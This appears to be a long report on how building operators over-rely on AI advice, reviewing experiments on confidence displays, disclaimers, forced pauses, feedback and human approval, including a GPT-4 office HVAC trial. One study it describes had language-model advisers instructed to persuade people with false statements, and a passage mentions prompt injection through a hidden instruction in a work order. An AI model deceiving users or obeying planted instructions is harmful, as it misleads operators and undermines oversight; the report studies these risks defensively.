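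They also varied the kind of mistake the AI made while keeping its overall accuracy constant. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. When the AI missed fewer stalls but raised more false alarms, the volunteers could reject the false alarms fairly easily, and their accuracy rose. For a building team that can quickly test a valve but seldom notices a leak unprompted, a model that reports too many leaks may be more useful than an equally accurate one that misses them. That advantage would disappear if the team grew tired of false alarms and stopped testing.

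Knowledgeable people can also reject a system too firmly. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 images of insects and similar animals, with labels from a simulated classifier that got 19 right. About half the participants had studied entomology for at least a year. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

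Novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy whether they saw its correct labels or its errors first, probably because they could not recognise the errors. Among the experienced participants who saw the correct labels first, 21 of 28 said their trust had started high and then fallen, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 said their trust rose when the labels became accurate, and 11 said they had never trusted the system at all. One noticed the improvement but said that "by then I distrusted the system's [outputs]".

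The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, but a chief engineer could plausibly react the same way. If a model misreads valve signals in its first week, the engineer may dismiss it and keep ignoring it after someone corrects the sensor names. A novice in the same building may never notice the errors or the correction.

Giving people expert knowledge can help them avoid relying on bad advice. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave some non-experts access to experts' knowledge while they chose loans to invest in with an AI assistant. Those participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. The experiment tested the effect of supplying domain knowledge, although Jung and colleagues cite it as evidence about people who already have it.

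It is less clear whether the investments improved. The published abstract reports no effect on overall performance, but Dikmen's *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants, and reports better performance. Supplying knowledge in a building would take little effort, though. A note beside the trend graph could state that "HWVlvPos" records a command and that air should not warm across the coil when the command is 0%.

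### Professionals with a language model

Few experiments have tested professionals with wrong advice from an actual language model, and the ones described here come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

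The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but did not exceed the model's accuracy alone. When physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they accepted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. These are the two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The second ratio is far above the 11% and 29% in the experiment on drone alerts, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

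The averages conceal a large difference that depended on how the physicians judged the cited passages.

| Physician's view of the passages | Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were very good at resisting wrong advice when they thought the evidence did not support it. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed convincing. A physician already inclined to accept the model's answer may have judged the passages more generously.

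Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians did not reliably distinguish a passage that established the answer from one that was only about the right disease. An engineer trying to find out why a heating valve is warm could make the same mistake with a genuine manual page that covers heating valves but not the cause of the warmth. Unlike the physicians, who were not allowed to consult other sources, the engineer could test the valve.

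If AI literacy were the decisive skill, training in it should protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

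The physicians who received erroneous recommendations in three cases scored an average of 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points. The training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group.

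A brief search found no comparable experiment with engineers or other technical professionals outside medicine. Surveys offer weaker evidence. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), senior software engineers reported putting language models ahead of documentation or colleagues less often than junior and mid-level engineers did. The senior engineers may be better at spotting errors, or they may have learned their work before these tools existed. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test respondents with wrong answers.

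For a building owner, the medical results support having an experienced person review consequential advice. They give little reason to accept that person's approval in place of a measurement, since even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. An experienced engineer's main advantage may be knowing which measurement to take.

### Losing the skill to check

An operator who lets a model make every diagnosis gets less practice and could gradually lose the ability to notice a bad one. A new technician might never develop that ability. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises this concern about trainee doctors who use a model as an answer engine, though much of the support it cites comes from opinion pieces and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve diagnosis in the short term, while the convenience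 may encourage trainees to think of fewer possibilities themselves.

Using a model might also teach people something. In Jung's experiment, participants rated their understanding of home energy use and energy bills higher after the session than before it, but the experiment did not test their knowledge. A single session is also little evidence about the effects of several years of use. The difference between senior and junior software engineers does not settle the question of long-term effects either, because a survey at one point in time cannot distinguish lost skill from skill that people have yet to develop.

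Knowledge of the particular building may be the most vulnerable, because staff often pass it on in conversation. At the Irish site, researchers learned about the fixed-open damper only from meetings. In the software survey, mid-level engineers were the group that most often reported using a language model in place of colleagues or meetings. If building technicians do the same, facts like the damper's position may never reach the next shift or the model.

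An operator can lose skill at catching a model's errors and still let fewer through if the model improves enough. Suppose an operator handles 100 diagnoses a year, the model gets 20 of them wrong, and the operator catches 80% of the errors, so four get through. Now suppose a better model makes only two errors a year, and the operator, who has little practice, catches just 20% of them. On average 1.6 get through, so the building is better off. But if an update or a batch of renamed sensors raises the error rate to its old level, 16 errors a year will get through instead of four.

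With little effort, an owner can monitor whether an operator's unaided diagnoses are becoming less accurate. Once a month, the operator could write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and a technician could then test the equipment to see whether the operator was right. It would take a few years of results to tell. The records would also give researchers the initial diagnoses they need to measure how much operators rely on the model.

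## Confidence statements, warnings, forced pauses and feedback

Operators take time to become more expert, but a software supplier can change how advice reaches them. The software could show the model's confidence or a warning, hold the advice back until the operator has given their own answer, or report later whether the advice was right. Any of these may reduce over-reliance simply by making operators follow less advice, including correct advice.

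A warning that makes people follow less advice, whether right or wrong, can cost more than it saves. In the earlier control-sequence example, 80% of the advice was right and worth €1,000, while wrong advice cost €3,000. If a warning reduces the share people follow by 10 percentage points for both kinds, it prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.10 × €3,000 = €60 per recommendation but gives up 0.8 × 0.10 × €1,000 = €80. A better intervention improves discrimination, the gap between the share of right advice people follow and the share of wrong advice they follow.

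### What a stated confidence is worth

Suppose a model gives 50 diagnoses a confidence of 98% and another 50 a confidence of 80%. If these figures are calibrated, about one diagnosis in the first group is wrong and about ten in the second. In the control-sequence example, a check is worth its cost whenever the chance of error exceeds 4%, so at those costs an operator can test the second group and skip the first. But if the model is overconfident and more than 4% of the first group are wrong, the operator would skip worthwhile checks, as happened with the vendor's accuracy claim earlier.

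In this example, the operator needs to check the advice at any stated confidence from 50% to 95%. The figure only helps the operator decide which check to do first.

Software can ask the model for a confidence figure, but the figure is often too high. It can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found in *Adjust for Trust* that counting answers across ten replies from a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, gave better-calibrated figures than asking the model for a number.

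Suppose ten replies about a unit that heats and cools simultaneously include seven that blame a leaking heating valve, two that blame a sensor and one that suspects deliberate drying. The leaking valve gets a confidence of 70%. Since the wording varies, the software first has to group replies that mean the same thing. It can then calculate semantic entropy, a measure of how scattered the meanings are, which *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes along with its limits:

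H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of replies in group k. The ten replies have an entropy of 1.16 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all ten named the same cause and 3.32 if each named a different one.

Low entropy means only that the model keeps giving the same answer, which may be wrong every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's main answer and 15 sampled replies are all wrong and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy can't detect these errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) quotes the method's detection score, which is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one. The score was 0.88 for errors that varied between replies but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

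*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also cites an analysis by Ding (2026) that included GPT-4.1's answers to very hard science questions. When more than 80% of its replies to a question agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is no longer current, but newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. Self-consistent errors were as common or more common in larger models, and the paper reports that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent.

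Ten matching replies may be little stronger evidence than the single confirmation in the earlier invented example, which lowered the chance of error only from 20% to 17%. An operator who sees "10 out of 10" might still take the diagnosis as certain.

### Doubt in words, scores and colours

A model can also express doubt in words, but its wording is not always a good guide to its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research that found English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. However, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can make people's answers more accurate.

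A 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues compared a personal and an impersonal way of expressing uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A building tool that puts "some uncertainty exists" under every diagnosis may therefore do little to reduce reliance on wrong ones.

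Villavicencio and colleagues tested uncertainty displays on 192 US adults who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each participant saw eight GPT-4o-mini answers, half of them wrong, to difficult medical questions, and could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a score for each argument. The fourth saw words highlighted in red where the model had given them a low probability.

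| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Coloured words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved discrimination or accuracy. The coloured words raised agreement overall, although they were meant to draw attention to doubtful passages. The single score appears to have narrowed the gap, but this could be due to chance.

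The diagram also discouraged checking. People with the diagram opened a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people without a display. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the paper's separate link figures for right and wrong answers, 11.8% and 20.4%, are both too low to average 31.8%, but all the figures show less checking with the diagram. An operator who sees "valve shut: 95%" in such a diagram may feel less need to open the trend log.

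Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to test the estimates people actually get. A display with better estimates might help more. Colouring individual words has another problem, because a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is. A model may split its probability between "leaking" and "passing", which many technicians use for the same valve fault, and the colour would then mark uncertainty about vocabulary rather than about the fault.

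### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a hidden answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two reasoning questions from a US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the law-school questions wrong half the time and varied the jar estimates from far too low to far too high.

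A control group saw the plain advice with its explanation. The second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The third group saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in a stronger red if it was below 37%. The fourth group saw an argument for the answer or the steps of a calculation, but had to work out the answer themselves.

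The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, and the advice counts as right if doing so improved the estimate.

| Advice | Law questions: right followed | Law questions: wrong followed | Gap | Jars: right followed | Jars: wrong followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
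| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Answer hidden | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

Highlighting and hiding the answer both made people follow wrong advice less often on the law questions, but people also seem to have followed right advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved discrimination between right and wrong advice, and only on the law questions (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons, counting three definitions of reliance on the jar estimates, so one p-value just below the usual threshold is weak evidence.

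The disclaimer's financial value would depend heavily on whether a building decision is more like the law questions or the jar task. In the control-sequence example, the disclaimer would gain €112 per recommendation if people responded to it as they did on the law questions. It would gain nothing if they responded as they did on the jars, because they would lose as much by rejecting right advice as they saved by rejecting wrong advice.

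Participants also could not do what the disclaimer asked, because the researchers had told them not to consult other sources. They could only think again. An operator can test the valve, so the disclaimer might be more useful in a building. However, Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer, as they do with frequent false alarms. An operator might see it forty times a day, compared with the four times participants saw it in the study. A building tool could instead display a specific warning only when it applies, such as "no temperature reading after the heating coil".

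All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful to participants, and the highlighting also made it seem less accurate. On the law questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. Feeling certain after reading a reply is therefore a poor reason for an operator to skip the check.

### Answering first, and waiting

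A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of an answer. The idea comes from safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Building software could hide the model's diagnosis until the operator has entered their own.

The best-known experiment with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites it as evidence that withholding information, or making people commit to a judgement first, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Both summaries cover over-reliance but not whether people still accepted correct advice,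 so they can't show that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Answering first is not enough protection by itself. The dermatology physicians in the earlier experiment all answered alone first, but still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. In the experiment on drone alerts, people who could question a language model gave up 89% of theirs. Bo's participants also had to answer first, so that experiment doesn't show how much worse they would have done without that step.

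A short wait is the mildest kind of forced pause. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people school science questions with advice from a simulated AI. When participants reported high trust, the software made them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When participants reported low trust, the software displayed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before giving the advice, although no extra reasoning took place. This had little effect, and a supplier would have trouble justifying the false message to customers.

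For an operator with forty alarms a day, a ten-second wait on each adds less than seven minutes, while a two-minute written first diagnosis adds 80 minutes. Operators asked to write that many diagnoses would probably start typing "unknown". It makes more sense to require a first answer only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as replacing a chiller. Hiding the answer also slows people down. In Bo's experiment, people who had to finish the jar calculation spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, as people who saw the plain advice.

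Software can also show a question instead of making the user wait. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people judged information better when the system phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or nothing. For the valve, the screen might show, "What else could warm the air while the valve's signal is 0%?"

### Reasons that depend on the user's trust

Operators may need a reason to accept a model's advice or a reason to doubt it, depending on how much they already trust the model. Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an assistant could give each person the appropriate kind of reason. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

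These ratings were closely linked to what people did next. Doctors diagnosing written cases accepted 26% of a simulated AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the assistant add reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons against it when trust was above 8. Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used LLaMA-3.1-8B to advise members of the public on the science questions, with 30 people in each group.

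| Measure | Trust level | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | Low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | High | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of under-reliance and over-reliance | Low or high | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final answers | Low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The first two rows could simply mean that people followed more advice when their trust was low and less when it was high. The third row is better evidence that people were telling right advice from wrong. Subtracting the sum from 100 gives the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that people followed, which rose from 16.5 points to 31.8. The paper reports no significance test for this small experiment, but most of the tests with a simulated AI also showed improvement. Giving reasons every time worked less well and sometimes did harm.

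To find reasons against an answer, the software asked the model each question ten times. If the user's trust was high, it showed the reasoning from a reply that had reached the opposite answer. If all ten replies agreed, it had no such reasoning to show. The method therefore offers no protection when the model repeats the same wrong answer in every reply, which is when a trusting user most needs it.

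Changing the reasons an assistant gives when a user's trust is low can also backfire. An operator may distrust a model because it keeps misreading valve signals, and an assistant that responds by arguing harder will make the operator more likely to drop a justified doubt. Trust should match the model's record on similar questions, and the software would have to know that record to judge whether it does.

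The software would also need an estimate of how much the operator trusts it. Few operators would rate their trust after every alarm, and the researchers had little success inferring it from behaviour. Estimates from the best of five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. Participants also developed their trust while being shown the correct answer after every question, which rarely happens in a building.

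### When people learn who was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the effects of such feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most cases the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first four conversations gave the adviser a good or bad record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

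In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded them in 95% of fifth conversations, compared with 80% for one that had been right twice and 61% for one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the answers. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's record made no difference.

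The third experiment is the strongest test of feedback because the researchers assigned feedback at random. They also chose a harder fifth question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students who talked with the assistant adopted the wrong answer.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
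|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback made students much less likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong, but more likely to follow a wrong answer from one that had always been right. Averaged over both kinds of assistant, students adopted the wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it.

The students had learned how reliable the assistant was, but not how to recognise a particular mistake. The first experiment supports this interpretation, because even with feedback, false answers in the fifth conversation were about as persuasive as true ones (82% and 76%). A building team that receives regular feedback on a good model may be especially easy to persuade on the rare occasions when the model is wrong, although relying more on an assistant with a good record is often sensible.

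The fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50% of those who disagreed with them. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in language models and lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes.

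Noticing a mistake may not make people trust an assistant less. In the experiments without feedback, students resisted the assistant's false answers more often than its true ones during the first four conversations, when they were fairly sure of their own answers, but they trusted it no less in the fifth. An operator might likewise reject a doubtful diagnosis and then accept the next one as readily as before, unless a test confirms that the first was wrong.

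The percentages may not apply to operators, who see ordinary errors over months and have more at stake. The researchers had told the assistants to persuade, including with false statements. The students were not paid for right answers and had all five conversations in one session.

### Why buildings seldom give this feedback

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why people outside a laboratory rarely get such clear feedback. People tend to ask about things they don't already know, and the results may come late, depend on many other causes or never become clear. All of these reasons apply to buildings, where a bill arrives weeks later and controls can hide a fault.

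Operators also get feedback on only some of the advice. If an operator rejects a recommendation to repair a valve, nobody finds out whether the repair would have helped. If operators test only suspicious diagnoses, their records overstate the model's error rate. Suppose they test the 30 most suspicious of 100 diagnoses and find 12 wrong, or 40%. They then test 20 of the other 70 at random and find one wrong, or 5%. The best estimate of the error rate for all 100 is (12 + 0.05 × 70) / 100 = 15.5%.

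### A log of advice and outcomes

A simple log of the advice, the decision, the check and the outcome could provide some of the missing feedback. The proposed log below includes an invented example based on the leaking valve.

| Entry | Example | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | AHU-7, 28 September. Raise the supply-air setpoint from 13 to 16 °C because the unit overcools the air. Confidence 85%; model name and version | Separates versions of the model and allows a test of its confidence figures |
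| Operator's first answer | "Not sure, possibly the heating valve" | Shows whether the advice changed the operator's mind |
| Decision | Accepted; setpoint changed on 30 September | Shows whether the operator relied on the advice |
| Check | Chosen at random. Heating valve commanded shut on 5 October; air at 20.0 °C before the coil and 24.0 °C after it | Gives evidence that doesn't depend on the model |
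| Result for the diagnosis | Wrong: valve leaked, confirmed when the technician removed it | Gives the operator an answer within days |
| Measured outcome | Cooling energy in October, adjusted for weather | Shows whether the action saved energy |
| Other changes | Tenant on the second floor left on 12 October | Warns against crediting the advice with every change |

The log needs separate entries for the diagnosis and the outcome because advice based on a wrong diagnosis can still reduce cooling, as in this example.

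To adjust for weather, an engineer can use cooling degree days, which add up how far each day's average outdoor temperature exceeds a fixed base. Suppose records from before the change show that

monthly cooling energy = 4,000 kWh + 60 kWh × (cooling degree days)

September had 100 degree days and used 10,000 kWh. October had 40 and used 6,100 kWh. The formula predicts 6,400 kWh for October at the old setpoint, so the estimated saving is 300 kWh, or about 5%. Comparing the two months directly would put the saving at 3,900 kWh, because it ignores the difference in degree days.

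Even that figure is uncertain. If the formula is typically wrong by 500 kWh a month, one month of data isn't enough to tell a saving of 300 kWh from none. If the errors are independent from month to month, the total saving after n months is 300n kWh, with a typical error of 500√n kWh. The saving reaches twice its error when 300n = 2 × 500√n, which takes about 11 months of similar cooling weather. By then the supplier may have changed the model, and more tenants may have moved.

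Switching between the old and new setpoints every week would often give an answer sooner, because both would be tested in similar weather and occupancy. For a diagnosis, a physical test is even faster. Each month, the owner could have staff test a small random sample of diagnoses, including ones the operators accepted without doubt and ones they rejected, and tell the operators the results.

Staff should sort the results by type of question, since an overall score would mostly make operators trust the model more or less in general. After a year, the log might show that the model diagnosed 17 of 18 valves correctly in units with a temperature sensor after the heating coil, but only 5 of 12 in units without one. The software could display the relevant count beside each new diagnosis. An operator who sees "5 of 12" has good reason to send a technician with a thermometer.

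## Human oversight: who decides, who reviews and what the law asks

An owner can also limit the harm from bad advice by deciding who may act on it. Human oversight means a named person can understand, question, refuse or reverse what a system proposes. This person's duties depend on whether the software can change anything in the building by itself.

### Four levels of responsibility

Neubauer and colleagues distinguish four levels of responsibility and argue that designers should choose one rather than accept the software's default. The table gives an invented task for each level.

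| Level | Building task | The person must know | The person must see | The person must be able to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model advises and a person decides | Raise the supply-air setpoint or test the heating valve | Which other faults cause the same symptoms | Air temperatures on both sides of the coil, with the valve's signal | The setpoint change, using a note of the old value |
| The model drafts and a person reviews | Write an energy model to assess new windows for a school | The school's real floor area and operating hours | The file's inputs beside the drawings and bills | Any edit, by returning to the last approved file |
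| The model acts where stakes are low | Adjust meeting-room setpoints between 20 and 23 °C | Which rooms these limits suit | A log of changes, room temperatures and complaints | Any setting, with an override that the model cannot cancel |
| The model acts where safety is at stake | Control the fans that clear fumes from a laboratory | The lowest safe airflow | Airflow from a sensor independent of the model | The model's control of the fans, by switching to a conventional controller |

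Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that restoring a setting does not recover wasted energy or reverse wear on equipment. Their paper draws on experience from two research projects, not a formal study. For the school, the last useful moment to review the energy model is before anyone signs the window contract.

Advice can be dangerous even when a person makes the decision. Neubauer's levels separate low stakes from high stakes only when the model acts by itself, so suggestions to switch off a coil's frost protection and to dim the corridor lights both count as advisory. Whether an automatic change is low-risk also depends on who is in the room, because an office worker may put on a sweater at 18 °C but a frail care home resident could become ill.

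Where safety is at stake, an override may come too late. For example, people may breathe fumes before anyone notices that a laboratory's fans have slowed. Neubauer and colleagues found no study in which a model acted in such a setting. Four studies let a model issue commands where stakes were low. In one, by Ko and Jain, the model set cooling temperatures directly, but only in a simulation.

Neubauer and colleagues would require three protections before a model takes on more than an advisory role: software that enforces fixed limits, a conventional controller that takes over when the model fails, and sensors that monitor the plant independently. They found none of these protections in any of the prototypes.

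The limits have to be outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. For the meeting rooms, a rule in the BMS could accept only setpoints from 20 to 23 °C and otherwise keep the previous value. Keeping the previous value is safer than changing the proposal to the nearest permitted value. If the model proposed 61 °C, the second method would heat the room to 23 °C, even though a proposal of 61 °C suggests that the model has misread its data. The rule would still apply if someone hid an instruction in a work order that the model reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

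### A trial of bounded control in Yokohama

Under bounded control, a model chooses settings within limits that people define. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a version of this in a 322 m² office in Yokohama, Japan. The office had seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people present on an average day.

Every two hours during the working day, software sent GPT-4 the room temperatures, current settings, estimated power use, outdoor conditions and workers' comfort ratings, which ran from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). GPT-4 proposed setting a temperature for each unit or switching it off. The software ran each query ten times and kept the most frequent answer. Operators checked that the settings were safe, and people entered them by hand.

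The prompt specified a range of 18 to 26 °C for GPT-4. Sawada and colleagues describe no separate software that enforced this range, so the operators would have had to notice any value outside it.

For comparison, the units also ran in their ordinary automatic mode at a constant 23 °C, the office's standard winter setting. In another version of the trial, a second model described a map of where people were and how the temperature varied across the room, and GPT-4 used this description as well. *Office-in-the-Loop* gives these daily averages, with a discomfort score that would be zero if everyone rated themselves comfortable:

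| Control | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 23 °C | 82.40 kWh | – | 1.180 |
| GPT-4 without the map | 42.92 kWh | 47.9% | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 with the map | 53.58 kWh | 35.0% | 0.874 |

The trial spanned about 7.5 weeks, from 15 January to 8 March, but it included a break of more than two weeks. GPT-4 ran without the map on 13 days. The constant setting probably ran on even fewer. Average consumption over the whole experiment was 54.1 kWh a day, so if b is the number of days at 23 °C and m the number of days with the map, then

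82.40b + 42.92 × 13 + 53.58m = 54.1 × (b + 13 + m)

The two periods contained 30 weekdays, so m cannot have been much above 12, and for any m up to that value, b is just over 5. If the published average covers all the trial days, the headline saving was calculated against a baseline of about five days.

Mild weather does not seem to explain the saving. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people present, Sawada and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 without the map saved 49.5 kWh a day, more than the unadjusted difference of 39.5 kWh. However, they took the electricity data from monthly bills and do not explain how they obtained daily figures.

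The choice of baseline matters more, because GPT-4 could lower the temperature and switch units off while the ordinary system had to hold 23 °C all day. In one area, GPT-4 set 20 °C after a worker reported feeling slightly cold, then switched the unit off once the ratings were comfortable. An attentive caretaker with the same freedom might have saved just as much. Sawada and colleagues also cite a two-month trial in another office, where a conventional predictive controller reduced HVAC energy use by 40%. The 47.9% saving therefore compares a flexible system with a rigid one, and the GPT-4 trial cannot show how much of that saving required a language model.

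The improvement in comfort is also uncertain. The participants belonged to the Mitsubishi Electric innovation centre where Sawada works, and if they knew which system was running, that could have influenced their ratings.

### What the operators did in the trial

Neubauer and colleagues class the trial as human-in-the-loop because people checked the settings, but Sawada and colleagues themselves write that the AI could choose settings "autonomously". The published results do not show which description is more accurate.

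GPT-4 without the map produced about 455 settings for seven units, at five rounds a day over 13 days. Sawada and colleagues do not report how many settings the operators refused or changed, how long the checks took or what information the operators used. If the operators changed none, the review may have been unnecessary, or it may have been a formality that would have let a bad setting through. If they changed fifty, some of the saving and comfort was due to them.

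At least one kind of mistake would have been hard to see from the settings alone. Without the map, GPT-4 could switch off the heating in an occupied area if nobody there had sent a rating. An operator who checked only for unsafe temperatures would have had no reason to object to "off", because the setting didn't show that people were there.

Careful review might also have cost more than the system saved. At an assumed price of $0.20 per kWh, the 39.5 kWh saved each day is worth $7.90. If an operator's time costs $60 an hour, spending two minutes on each of the five rounds costs $10 a day. A small office would do better to enforce fixed limits automatically and have someone read the log once a week, though ten minutes of daily review might be worth the cost in a large building.

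### Does human approval make advice safe?

Relying on a person to approve a model's advice assumes that the approver has the time to examine it, the competence to judge it, evidence that does not come from the model, the authority to refuse it and an incentive to do so. Many owners would feel comfortable with this arrangement because they expect a responsible approver to stop bad advice before it does harm.

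All five conditions have to hold for the same piece of advice, so an organisation can do fairly well on each one and still let many errors through. Suppose each condition holds 90% of the time and the approver catches an error only when all five do. If the conditions are independent, they all hold in 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases, so the approver stops about 12 of 20 wrong recommendations. Depending on how the failures overlap, the number could be anywhere from 10 to 18.

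The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified several of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating most of a job leaves people with tiring monitoring and rare interventions that they get little practice for. Automation therefore increases the need for training.

Bainbridge observed that a person cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer processes more information than the person can, and does so faster. The person can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The 16 °C setpoint in the leaking-valve example looks acceptable, and testing the valve takes time.

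**Competence.** Neubauer and colleagues write that most facility management teams lack the expertise to analyse retrofits, resolve faults and optimise operation. A team may buy an AI assistant because it lacks this expertise, but it may then be unable to catch the assistant's errors. Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills through regular manual work or simulator practice. In a building, the monthly diagnosis proposed earlier, which staff do without the assistant, could serve the same purpose.

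**Independent evidence.** An approver who sees only the model's recommendation and reasons can judge little except how convincing they are. Sawada and colleagues later gave three newer models the data from one day of their trial and asked for the best settings with a mathematical justification. All three recommended the same temperatures but justified them with different equations. An approver could have found any of these justifications reasonable without learning whether the temperatures suited the office.

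The building's own displays may not help either. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure until the failure becomes too large for the control to handle, as the cooling coil hides the leaking valve.

**Authority.** A "reject" button gives an approver little authority if the contract requires the technician to follow the software, or if the refusal has no lasting effect. A system that issues new settings every two hours, like the one in Yokohama, could bring back a rejected setting in the next round, so an override has to last until a person cancels it. Zech and colleagues regard manual overrides as essential and warn that operators will disable a system they do not trust.

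A maintenance contractor on a fixed fee may gain nothing from refusing bad advice. An employee may even have a reason to approve it, because an employee who follows the model and gets a bad result can put some of the blame on the software, while one who wrongly rejects the advice has to explain the decision alone. By contrast, a manager who gets blamed for every complaint about a cold room but gets no credit for a lower bill may reject every suggestion, including the good ones.

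### Green's objection and the replies to it

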